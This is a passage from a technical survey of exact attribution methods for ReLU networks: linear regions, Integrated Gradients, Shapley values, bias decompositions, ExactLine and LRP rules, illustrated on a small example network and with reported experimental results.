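| Synthetic points | 2 | 22 | 266 | 41 |
| Ankle boots and bags | 784 | 10 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 784 | 10 | 23 | 18 |

The image counts include only the activation patterns that the images produce. In the full 784-dimensional input space, the eight first-layer units alone can produce all 2⁸ = 256 on/off combinations, unless their weight vectors are linearly dependent.

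In the sparse network for coats and pullovers, a single region contained 3,932 of the 4,000 coats and 3,942 of the 4,000 pullovers, so the network applied the same linear classifier to more than 98 per cent of the training images. Four inequalities bounded this region, each requiring a particular unit to be on. The next largest region, where one of those units was off, contained 42 images.

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's predictions on altered copies of an input. LIME was too slow to run on the full test sets, so they sampled 600 images from each. OpenBox reproduced all of the network's predictions, while LIME's predictions differed from them, by a wide margin for coats and pullovers. Some of LIME's predicted probabilities also fell outside the range from 0 to 1. When they compared each image's explanation with that of its nearest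 neighbour, OpenBox gave both images identical weights in about half the cases, and LIME's explanations were less similar overall. Setting the top-ranked pixels to zero also changed the sparse network's predictions more when the ranking came from OpenBox.

OpenBox repeats the network's own arithmetic, so reproducing its predictions is not an achievement. It also requires the network's weights, whereas LIME requires only the network's outputs. Neighbours agree largely because the networks are small, which means there are few regions between one input and the next. The pixel test is better evidence because it measures how the network responds to a change, and the extraction is not guaranteed to predict that response.

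Exact extraction also avoids sampling noise. Barua and colleagues took 15 test inputs from each of five datasets and explained each input 50 times with different random seeds. On Spambase, a set of emails with 57 features, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.09 for LIME and 0.51 for SHAP. It was 1 for the exact model because the calculation has no random step.

### How many regions there are, and how small

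An exact linear model can predict the effect of a change only if the changed input stays in the region. Lee and colleagues show that the distance from an input to the nearest boundary is

the smallest value of |z| / ‖∇z‖ over all the ReLU units

where z is the value entering a unit and ∇z is its gradient with respect to the network's input. For G at (3, 1), the units give 2/1, 1/1 and 1/√2, so the nearest boundary is the diagonal, about 0.71 away. Barua and colleagues divide by the length of the unit's own weight vector instead, which gives a distance in the input space only for units in the first layer.

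Lee and colleagues measured these distances in a network with four hidden layers of 300 ReLUs, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each of the 10,000 test images fell into a different region. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the median distance to a boundary was 0.0006. They also measured how much a single pixel's value could change before the image left its region. For the most sensitive pixel the median was 0.0053, between one and two of the 255 steps in an ordinary greyscale image. For a quarter of the images, changing that pixel by about half a step was enough to leave the region.

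The output is continuous across a boundary, but its slopes can change. In a separate experiment with an 18-layer image network, Lee and colleagues took 1,024 photographs and searched near each one for the image whose gradient differed most from the original's, changing no pixel by more than 8/256. Only 42 of the altered images received a different predicted class. Explanations based on the slopes could therefore differ for two images that look alike and have the same prediction.

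Counting every region is feasible only for very small networks. Networks usually have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves this for the average network with random initial weights and finds that it still holds during training. But *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) states that the typical number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. It cites an MNIST network with only 22 hidden units whose millions of regions took tens of hours to count. Berzins's method tracks the edges where boundaries meet and can process millions of pieces in seconds, but it becomes impractical above eight inputs.

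Listing only the regions that contain training data takes much less computation than listing every region, but new inputs often fall outside them. For Spambase, Barua and colleagues found that the training emails fell in 195 regions of a network with one hidden layer of 8 units, and in 1,981 regions of a network with three layers of 16, 8 and 4 units. In the deeper network, the test emails fell in 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training email. One more extraction gives the linear model for a new email in such a region, but the stored models don't fully describe the network.

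### Making regions larger

Lee and colleagues also changed the training so that regions would grow. For each unit they added a penalty proportional to

‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|)

This penalty favours small gradients and values well away from zero, both of which increase the distance to the boundary. On MNIST, the median single-pixel distance rose tenfold, to 0.053, while accuracy stayed at 98 per cent. Giving up one percentage point of accuracy raised it to 0.159, and the test images then shared 8,523 regions. For the 18-layer photograph network, the median of the largest gradient change fell by only 6 per cent. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) uses a related penalty that also pushes the decision boundary away from the training points. Both methods require retraining, so neither helps explain a network already in use.

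Regions can be merged without retraining the network. If neighbouring regions have the same linear model, as the three regions where G is zero do, the explanation stays exact. In Lee and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network, such merging would not have put any two of the 10,000 test images in the same region, because the linear model at each image had different weights. Merging regions whose models are merely similar would produce larger regions, but the explanation would be approximate.

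### Explaining one path at a time

In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) instead split the computation at an input into paths. A path is a connected set of hidden units, and multiplying the weights along its connections from input to output gives its linear model. The full local linear model is the sum of the models for all active paths with one unit per layer, plus the remaining biases. At (3, 1), G has one path through the first hidden unit, which contributes x1 − 1, and another through the second, which contributes −x2.

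Lim and colleagues object to the full model because it mixes evidence for and against a class. In their example, a network has the exact local model 5 − 2x1 at the input (1, 4). One path contributes x2 − x1 and another contributes 4 − x1 − x2, so the effects of x2 cancel. They explain the positive prediction using only the path x2 − x1, which counts x2 as evidence for it, even though a small increase in x2 leaves the output unchanged. Reading the path's weights as the network's local behaviour would be a mistake, because they describe only one part of the internal computation.

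To choose a path, the algorithm works backward from the output. In each layer, it keeps a limited number of units that most strongly favour the target class over the other classes. The user sets how many units to keep and how many layers to cover. Below the last of those layers, it uses the full linear model.

Lim and colleagues tested the resulting pixel scores by insertion and by deletion. A low deletion score means that removing the top-ranked pixels quickly destroys the prediction. The "full model" columns below are for pixel scores computed by multiplying the weights of the full local linear model by the input.

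| Images and network | Insertion: path | Insertion: full model | Insertion: best other | Deletion: path | Deletion: full model | Deletion: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes, VGG16 | 0.936 | 0.883 | 0.928 | 0.179 | 0.215 | 0.168 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 0.805 | 0.689 | 0.762 | 0.179 | 0.180 | 0.172 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 0.833 | 0.742 | 0.790 | 0.239 | 0.142 | 0.148 |

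Paths scored best on insertion every time, but on CIFAR-10 they scored much worse than the full model on deletion. The scores also vary with the user's settings. A high insertion score does not show that a path captures how the network reached its answer, since Zhang and McMillan's optimised rankings scored well while relying largely on other channels.

Paths can still help diagnose errors. For a picture of a fox, separate paths highlighted the eyes and the ears. For a picture of a mantis that the network had labelled "prison", the path for that label highlighted a background that resembled bars.

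### Explaining a whole range of inputs

If one region is too small to be informative, we can list every region in a range of inputs that matters to the user. Dethise and Canini's *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks* does this with a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. A standard solver finds an activation pattern that occurs in the range, excludes it, and repeats until none remain. Each pattern gives a linear model and the exact region where that model applies.

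Raw weights are hard to compare when features have different scales, so Dethise and Canini multiply each weight by the width of the feature's range, or by the feature's standard deviation if it has no fixed range. They can also restrict the search to inputs where a particular output is highest.

One of their cases is Pensieve, a network that chooses the bit rate for streaming video from 25 inputs. They fixed 23 inputs at their averages and mapped every region for the other two, the amount of video in the buffer and one measurement of network speed. The chosen bit rate never fell as conditions improved, but it jumped from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second, skipping the available 1,200. Sampling points could have suggested that Pensieve skips 1,200, but only the complete list of regions establishes that it does so everywhere on the map. With other values for the 23 fixed inputs, the map could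 look different.

They also trained a network on a known function of five inputs, whose relevant inputs differ between the four quarters of the map. The extracted weights mostly matched the function, but in several small areas an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one. Because the extraction is exact, these errors must come from what the network learned. With LIME or SHAP, they could also have come from the explanation.

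Dethise and Canini also averaged the weights over all regions, in proportion to their volume, to decide which features to keep when training a new network. This worked less well. On a credit dataset, keeping 12 of 24 features lowered test accuracy from 74.0 to 68.4 per cent, and keeping only one gave 68.0 per cent. They did not compare this with other ways of choosing features.

Their examples took from seconds to a few minutes, but the solver's running time has no upper limit, and network size predicts it poorly. They consider the method unsuitable for image and language models and intend it for small networks whose inputs have a clear meaning.

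## Computing gradient and Shapley attributions

The local linear model at an input already contains one attribution. Its weights are the gradient, which lists the output's slope in each feature:

aᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

For G at (3, 1) the gradient is (1, −1). These slopes are exact for any change that keeps the input in its region.

The gradient ignores how large the features are. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

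aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

For G this gives (3, −1). In a linear model without a constant, such scores divide the output exactly. But the local model of G at (3, 1) is x1 − x2 − 1, and the scores add up to 2 although the output is 1, because they leave out the constant −1. (In a ReLU network, gradient times input gives the same scores as LRP-0, a rule that works backward layer by layer.)

The formula for Integrated Gradients is

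aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The integral is the feature's average slope along the line from the baseline x′ to the input. In a piecewise-linear network, the slope changes only where the line crosses from one region into another, so the integral is a finite sum of the regions' slopes, each weighted by the fraction of the line inside that region.

With a zero baseline, the line to (3, 1) runs through the points (3t, t). The first hidden unit of G switches on at t = 1/3, but the output unit stays off until 3t − t − 1 exceeds zero, at t = 1/2. Both slopes are therefore 0 on the first half of the line, and on the second half they are 1 and −1:

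x1: 3 · ½ · 1 = 1.5

x2: 1 · ½ · (−1) = −0.5

The scores add up to 1, the full change in output.

The Shapley value doesn't use slopes. It averages each feature's effect over all orders of switching from baseline to input, which for two features takes four outputs:

G(0, 0) = 0, G(3, 0) = 2, G(0, 1) = 0, G(3, 1) = 1

If x1 goes first, it adds 2 and x2 then takes away 1. If x2 goes first, it adds nothing and x1 then adds 1. The averages are (1.5, −0.5). For n features the formula is

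aᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [F(S and i) − F(S)]

where F(S) is the output when the features in S have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. Piecewise linearity offers no general shortcut here. The formula needs 2ⁿ outputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for an image of 100 × 100 pixels even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. They recommend between 20 and 300 gradient calculations for Integrated Gradients.

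Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree at (3, 1) by coincidence. At (4, 1), where the output is 2, they differ:

| Method | G at (3, 1) | Sum | G at (4, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | 2 | (4, −1) | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 | (2.67, −0.67) | 2 |
| Shapley value | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 |

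Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both add up slopes along paths from baseline to input, and any such path gives a complete attribution. Integrated Gradients takes the straight path, while the Shapley value averages over the paths that change one feature at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable features with equal values. The Shapley value also has this property, but it averages over several paths.

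### Where the constant goes

The constant in a local linear model comes from the network's biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, divide it among them exactly. For a ReLU network with biases b₁, b₂, and so on,

F(x) = sum of xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ + sum of bₖ · ∂F/∂bₖ

To see why, take a ReLU network without biases. Doubling its input doubles the value entering every unit and switches no unit on or off, so the output doubles too. The output is therefore proportional to distance from the origin along any ray, and it equals the sum of each feature value times its slope. The same argument covers a network with biases if each bias is treated as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. The second sum contains the contributions of those extra inputs.

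The only nonzero bias in G is the −1 in the first hidden unit. At (3, 1), the derivative of the output with respect to this bias is 1, so the bias contributes −1. Adding this to the input contributions of 3 and −1 gives the output, 1.

The constant can carry a lot of information because it changes from region to region. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Using only the constants, a network classified more than 30 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. Batch normalization also adds to the constant, since it shifts the values by stored averages. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these shifts were often much larger than the network's explicit biases.

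The simplest remedy is to report the constant as a separate score. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) adds one column for the constant to a table of gradient-times-input scores for every class. In its numerical check, the two sums matched the output to within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, the level of rounding error.

With the bias included, the attributions sum to the output itself, not to its change from a baseline, as Sarpong and Commey note. For F(x) = x + 5 at x = 2, the decomposition attributes 2 to the feature and 5 to the bias. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also attributes 2 to the feature but omits the 5, because it is present at the baseline too.

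The way the constant is divided among individual biases depends on how the network is written, even though the total depends only on the function. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has slope 0 and output 1 at x = 2, and Srinivas and Fleuret's decomposition assigns the whole output to the output layer's bias. The same function can be written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has no output bias, and the decomposition then assigns the whole output to the bias of the third hidden unit.

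For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret also turn the decomposition into a picture called FullGrad. A convolutional layer applies the same bias at every position, so its contributions form a map of the image. FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the image, and sums the maps. The picture is no longer exact, because the absolute values discard the contributions' signs, the rescaling discards their relative sizes, and the sum leaves out biases in fully connected layers, which have no position in the image.

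Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the pixels that each method ranked least important in ImageNet photographs and measured how much the output changed. FullGrad did better than the gradient, Integrated Gradients and two other methods. In another test, they deleted pixels to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. FullGrad worked better there without absolute values, because the task depends on distinguishing evidence for the 8 from evidence against it. They advise choosing the processing to suit the application, so the evidence that FullGrad's pictures are accurate comes from experiments, not from the exact formula behind them.

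### What no saliency map can satisfy at once

A saliency map is an attribution with one score per input feature, usually drawn as an image. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency method can have both of the following properties for all piecewise-linear functions.

*Weak dependence* means that within a region the scores depend only on that region's weights and constant, so they are the same for every input in the region. *Completeness* has a looser definition here than usual: the scores and the input together must be enough to work out the output. (A second version, for methods with a baseline, asks for the change in output and also allows the scores at the baseline.)

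The proof is a counting argument. With D features, a linear model has D + 1 parameters (D weights and a constant), but a saliency map has only D scores. Under weak dependence, two different linear models must therefore share a map. Any formula for recovering the output from the map and the input would then give the same answer for both models throughout the region, although their outputs differ. The counting step requires scores that vary continuously with the model's weights and constant. Otherwise, a method could store two numbers in one by interleaving their digits, though the usual attribution methods don't do this.

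For completeness in the ordinary sense the conflict is easier to see. Scores that stay the same throughout a region have the same sum throughout it, while the output changes. The gradient has weak dependence and is not complete. Integrated Gradients is complete, so its scores must change within a region, and even their order can change. Srinivas and Fleuret give an example that jumps away from the diagonal, so no ReLU network could compute it, but a continuous function gives the same scores:

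F(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 1) + 3x2 − 2·ReLU(x2 − 1)

Whenever both features are above 1, this function equals 3x1 + x2. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives:

| Input | Slopes | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | 10 | 6 |

Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two rows counter-intuitive because the output is more sensitive to x1 at all three inputs. That objection assumes the scores should describe local behaviour. The scores are correct as a division of the change from the baseline. Until x1 and x2 reach 1, x2 raises the output three times as fast as x1, and at (1.5, 1.5) x2 has still contributed more in total.

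The theorem does not apply to the full decomposition because it scores every bias as well as every feature. Within a region, the slopes and the biases' contributions are constant, and together with the input they give the output exactly. However, the list of scores is much longer, and most of the scores are about units inside the network.

### Networks without biases

The theorem does not apply to networks without biases. In these networks, each region's linear model has no constant term, so the gradient and the input determine the output.

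Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) build on this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. In a network without biases, F(tx) = t·F(x) for every positive t, so the slopes are the same at tx and x. The line from a zero baseline to the input stays in one linear region, so the average slope along it is the slope at the input, and Integrated Gradients equals gradient times input. One gradient calculation replaces the integral. The result covers networks with ReLU, leaky ReLU, average pooling and max pooling, provided every bias is zero, including the shifts in normalization layers.

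Removing the bias from G gives ReLU(ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2)), whose output at (3, 1) is 2. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both give (3, −1), which now sums to the output. The Shapley value is (2.5, −0.5), so it does not equal the other two.

Deleting the biases from a trained network changes the function it computes. Hesse and colleagues instead trained ImageNet classifiers with and without biases. The table gives the top-5 accuracy, which is the percentage of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels, and the average relative difference between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

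| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21 | 78.54 | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44 | 90.25 | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56 | 91.12 | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The small differences in the last column come from approximating the integral. The column before it shows that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave very different scores on an ordinary network, which matters to anyone who uses gradient times input as a faster substitute.

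The bias-free method saves the most computation when training itself uses attributions, for example to discourage a network from relying on certain features. Hesse and colleagues compared their method with Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines. Expected Gradients needed about 32 baselines to match the bias-free method when predicting ten-year survival from medical records. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, training with 32 baselines took about 130 times as long as training with the bias-free method.

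A network without biases also always outputs zero for an all-zero input, and its ranking of the classes doesn't change when every input value shrinks by the same factor. When Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of the test images, the bias-free AlexNet's accuracy therefore stayed constant, while the ordinary AlexNet's fell sharply. This insensitivity to scale would be a defect in a task where overall size matters, such as deciding whether a dose is too high. The shortcut also works only for the zero baseline, which tends to give low scores to features whose values are close to zero. Hesse and colleagues recommend checking whether a particular model can do without biases before relying on the method.

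### Finding the crossings exactly

Most software approximates Integrated Gradients by averaging the slopes at m evenly spaced points on the line. If m is 20 and the first point is the baseline, nine points fall in the active region of G, so the result is (1.35, −0.45) instead of the exact (1.5, −0.5). More points would reduce the error, but for a large network nobody knows in advance how many are enough.

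ExactLine, which Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) present in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, finds the crossings instead. It works through the network one layer at a time:

1. A linear layer turns a straight line into another straight line, so it adds no crossings.
2. At a ReLU layer, a unit whose input runs from q to r along a segment crosses zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way. If this lies between 0 and 1, ExactLine cuts the segment there.
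3. The next layer repeats this for every segment separately. For max pooling, the cuts come where a different value in a patch becomes the largest.
4. Within each final segment, the slopes are constant. ExactLine calculates them once, at the midpoint, multiplies them by the change in each feature over the segment, and adds up the results.

On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the input to the first hidden unit of G rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero at t = 1/3. The input to the output unit falls from 0 to −1/3 between t = 0 and t = 1/3, then rises to 1 at t = 1, crossing zero at t = 1/2. These two crossings divide the line into three segments, and only the last has nonzero slopes, (1, −1). The features change by 1.5 and 0.5 over that segment, so multiplying each change by its slope gives the exact scores (1.5, −0.5).

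In a network with l layers of d ReLUs each, the number of segments grows at most like d^l, far more slowly than the number of possible activation patterns. In practice, most ReLUs never switch along the line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often finishes in seconds for networks with over 60,000 units.

They used the exact scores to measure the error of the usual approximation on three networks for CIFAR-10, with a black image as the baseline. For each image they followed the standard advice and took enough points for the scores to add up to roughly the change in output. The average relative errors were 25, 24 and 45 per cent. They also counted how many gradient calculations different methods needed:

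| Network | Average error with the usual rule | Exact method | Evenly spaced points for 5% error | Trapezoidal rule for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 24% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 45% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

The trapezoidal rule gives the two end points half the weight of the others. The last two columns leave out images that needed more than 1,000 points, so they understate how many points are needed for reliable accuracy.

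Checking the sum is not enough because errors in different features can cancel. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the approximate scores and the change in output equals the combined integration error across all features. The paper uses this result to justify judging accuracy by the gap, but the result does not limit the error in any single feature. For the function in the previous table, using a single point at the baseline gives slopes of 1 and 3, so the scores at the input (2, 2) are 2 and 6. These add up to 8, the true change in output, although the correct scores are 4 and 4.

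Other networks need fewer points. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) integrates the contributions of paths through the network and found negligible error at 64 steps on 1,012 images of the digit 3. It measured error against the same calculation with 512 steps, because a single path has no exact formula. Someone producing an attribution can make a similar comparison by using several times as many points and seeing whether the individual scores change, which is a better check than the sum of the scores. ExactLine makes this check unnecessary if the network is small enough.

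### Jumps at region borders

The gradient can jump at a border between regions, even though the output is continuous. The jump is always perpendicular to the border, because if the two linear models had different slopes along the border, their outputs would differ there.

Gradient times input jumps from about (3, −2) just below the border of G at (3, 2) to (0, 0) just above it, although the output is practically zero on both sides.

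Integrated Gradients usually avoids such jumps, because moving the input slightly past a border adds only a short new segment to the line. Its scores for G shrink gradually to zero as the input approaches (3, 2) from below. The scores can still jump at a border that contains the whole line. For max(x1, x2) with a zero baseline, they are (1.01, 0) at (1.01, 1) and (0, 1.01) at (1, 1.01), because the two lines lie on opposite sides of the diagonal. In a network without biases, every border where the function bends contains the line from the origin to any point on it, so the shortcut for bias-free networks produces jumps at all of those borders.

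The Shapley value with a fixed baseline never jumps, since it is a weighted sum of outputs and the outputs are continuous.

SmoothGrad reduces the jumps by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, use the fact that this average is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's average output over the noisy inputs:

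F_σ(x) = average of F(x + ε), where ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ

Near (3, 2), with σ = 0.2, the averaged gradient of G is approximately (p, −p), where p is the probability that a noisy input lands below the border. It is (0.64, −0.64) at (3, 1.9) and (0.36, −0.36) at (3, 2.1). The plain gradient is (1, −1) at the first point and (0, 0) at the second. The averaged scores are more stable, but they describe how the output behaves over a neighbourhood whose size the user chose, not the slopes of G on either side of the border. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus has a similar effect.

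Averaging also multiplies the cost. Smoothing Integrated Gradients with 50 noisy copies and 200 points takes 10,000 gradient calculations for each input. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a method that needs only the 200. At each step along the line, it divides the change in output among the features using weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / (sum of exp(gⱼ²/τ) over all features j)

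where gᵢ is the slope in feature i and τ is a setting that makes the weights more even as it increases. Across eleven image networks and two datasets, Myana and colleagues report attributions about 47 times as stable under small changes to the input as those of the next-best method, with similar results when they inserted or deleted the top-ranked pixels.

The formula can seriously misrepresent features' contributions. Its weights are always positive, so a feature that lowers the output can't receive a negative score while the output is rising. For G at (3, 1), both squared slopes are equal wherever the output changes, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5), which hides the negative effect of x2. Unused features also receive credit. For the function F(x1, x2) = x1 at (1, 1), with a zero baseline and the recommended τ = 3, the scores are about 0.58 and 0.42, although x2 has no effect. The stability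 guarantee also assumes that gradients change at a limited rate, which is false for a ReLU network wherever its slopes jump. High stability alone is easy to achieve, since giving every feature the same score would be even more stable.

### Averages over many inputs

Many Shapley methods fill in the missing features with values from the data, instead of a single baseline, and average the resulting outputs. Since this average depends only on the network's outputs and the data, these methods are implementation invariant. But the scores aren't necessarily piecewise linear, as Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*.

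Their example is ReLU(x1 − x2), with both features between 0 and 1. If the features are independent and every value is equally likely, their formula gives

score of x1 = ¼·[x1² − (1 − x2)²] + ½·ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1/12

score of x2 = ¼·[(1 − x2)² − x1²] + ½·ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1/12

The squares appear because averaging over one feature means integrating a ramp whose length depends on the other. The function is flat at 0 around both (0.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.3), so the gradient is (0, 0) at both points. The Shapley scores are (−0.083, −0.083) at the first and (−0.203, 0.037) at the second. The points share an activation pattern and a local linear model, so these are not enough to determine the Shapley scores.

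For tree-based models, which split the inputs into boxes and give a constant output in each, Filom and colleagues prove that the scores are also constant on boxes. The slanted borders of ReLU networks rule out a similar result. The curvature in their example, however, depends on averaging over a continuous range of values. With a single baseline, the Shapley value of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, because it is a weighted sum of finitely many piecewise-linear functions. In the active region of G, for instance, the score of x1 is x1 − x2/2 − 1. The Shapley value is also piecewise linear when averaged over a finite set of data rows, though each row adds its own borders. Integrated Gradients is curved even with a single baseline. In the same region, it gives x1 a score of x1·(1 − 1/(x1 − x2)).

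Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, derive an exact formula for a whole family of averaging methods. They begin with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and let the user decide how much credit each feature should get for each box. Any continuous function is a limit of sums of such functions. If the attribution of a sum is the sum of the attributions, and nearly equal functions get nearly equal scores, the choice for boxes fixes the scores for every continuous function. Each score is then a weighted average of the network's output, or more generally a weighted integral. For a piecewise-linear network with regions P,

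aⱼ = sum over all regions P of μⱼ(P) · (w_P · m_P + b_P)

Here w_P and b_P are the weights and constant of the region's linear model, μⱼ(P) is the region's total weight in feature j's average, and m_P is the region's centre of mass under that weighting. The formula holds because the average of a linear function over a region equals its value at the centre of mass.

One member of the family fixes feature j at its value and averages the output over all the other features, as partial dependence plots do. For G at (3, 1), let both features vary uniformly from 0 to 5. With x1 fixed at 3, the output is positive for x2 between 0 and 2, which is two fifths of the range. Its average there is 1, the value at the midpoint x2 = 1, so x1 scores 2/5 × 1 = 0.4. With x2 fixed at 1, the output is positive for x1 between 2 and 5, which is three fifths of the range. Its average there is 1.5, the value at the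 midpoint x1 = 3.5, so x2 scores 3/5 × 1.5 = 0.9.

These scores are average outputs rather than contributions to a difference, so they don't add up to the output, and x2 gets the higher score although raising it lowers the output. Taimeskhanov and Garreau deliberately gave up completeness and the requirement that an unused feature must score zero, because they consider the usual requirements too restrictive. They argue that any method meeting those requirements resembles gradient times input, and they prove this for smooth functions with a bound that grows with the function's curvature. They extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing them, but the curvature at a kink grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, so the bound becomes uninformative. Hesse and colleagues found that the methods can differ by 79 to 98 per cent in practice.

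To use the formula, one must know the size and centre of mass of every region that has weight in the average. For a network with a few inputs, software can list these regions and calculate the scores exactly. For high-dimensional models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau's program estimates the averages by random sampling.

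## Computing layer-by-layer decompositions

Another family of attribution methods passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share of the output among the units that feed it. One forward pass and one backward pass give all the scores. There are many ways to divide a share, and on a ReLU network one of the simplest gives exactly gradient times input.

### The backward pass and its rules

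Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LRP. It gives every unit a number called its relevance. The relevance of the output unit is the output itself. Suppose unit i has the value xᵢ and feeds unit j in the next layer through the weight wᵢⱼ. The value entering unit j is

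zⱼ = sum over i of xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

LRP-0 divides the relevance Rⱼ in proportion to the terms of this sum:

Rᵢ = sum over j of (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The bias absorbs the remaining share, bⱼ/zⱼ.

In G at (3, 1), the output unit has relevance 1, and the value entering it is 2 − 1 = 1. The first hidden unit therefore gets 2/1 of the relevance, which is 2, and the second gets −1. The value entering the first hidden unit is 3 − 1 = 2, so x1 gets 3/2 of 2, which is 3, and the bias gets −1. The second hidden unit's only input is x2, which gets all of that unit's −1. The scores for x1 and x2 are therefore (3, −1).

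A share can exceed the whole, as it does here, because positive and negative terms partly cancel in zⱼ. If zⱼ is close to zero, the ratios become very large. The epsilon rule limits them by adding a positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = sum over j of xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The gamma rule favours positive contributions. For layers whose inputs are never negative, it is LRP-0 with every weight w replaced by w + γw⁺, where w⁺ = max(0, w), and every bias changed in the same way:

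Rᵢ = sum over j of xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / [sum over k of xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) + bⱼ + γbⱼ⁺] · Rⱼ

The alpha-beta rule handles the two signs separately. Let zⱼ⁺ be the sum of the positive terms in zⱼ, including the bias if it is positive, and zⱼ⁻ the sum of the negative ones. Then

Rᵢ = sum over j of [α·(xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β·(xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻/zⱼ⁻] · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

(Bach and colleagues add the second term instead of subtracting it, so their condition is α + β = 1.) Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions:

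Rᵢ = sum over j of (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺/zⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ

The gamma rule connects LRP-0, at γ = 0, with the z-plus rule, which it approaches as γ grows. On G at (3, 1) the rules give very different scores:

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.6 | −0.33 | −0.27 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
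| z-plus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The epsilon row sums to less than 1 because ε absorbs relevance. The alpha-beta row sums to 0 because the second hidden unit has no negative contributions, so the rule doubles the unit's positive share and subtracts nothing. The condition α − β = 1 therefore preserves the total only at units with contributions of both signs.

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

Take one layer of ReLU units with outputs hⱼ = max(0, zⱼ). Suppose that each unit's relevance is its output times the slope of the network's output F in that unit:

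Rⱼ = hⱼ · ∂F/∂hⱼ

Putting this into LRP-0 gives

Rᵢ = sum over j of xᵢwᵢⱼ · (hⱼ/zⱼ) · ∂F/∂hⱼ

The ratio hⱼ/zⱼ equals the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for a unit that is off. By the chain rule, the right side is therefore xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, which is gradient times input for this layer.

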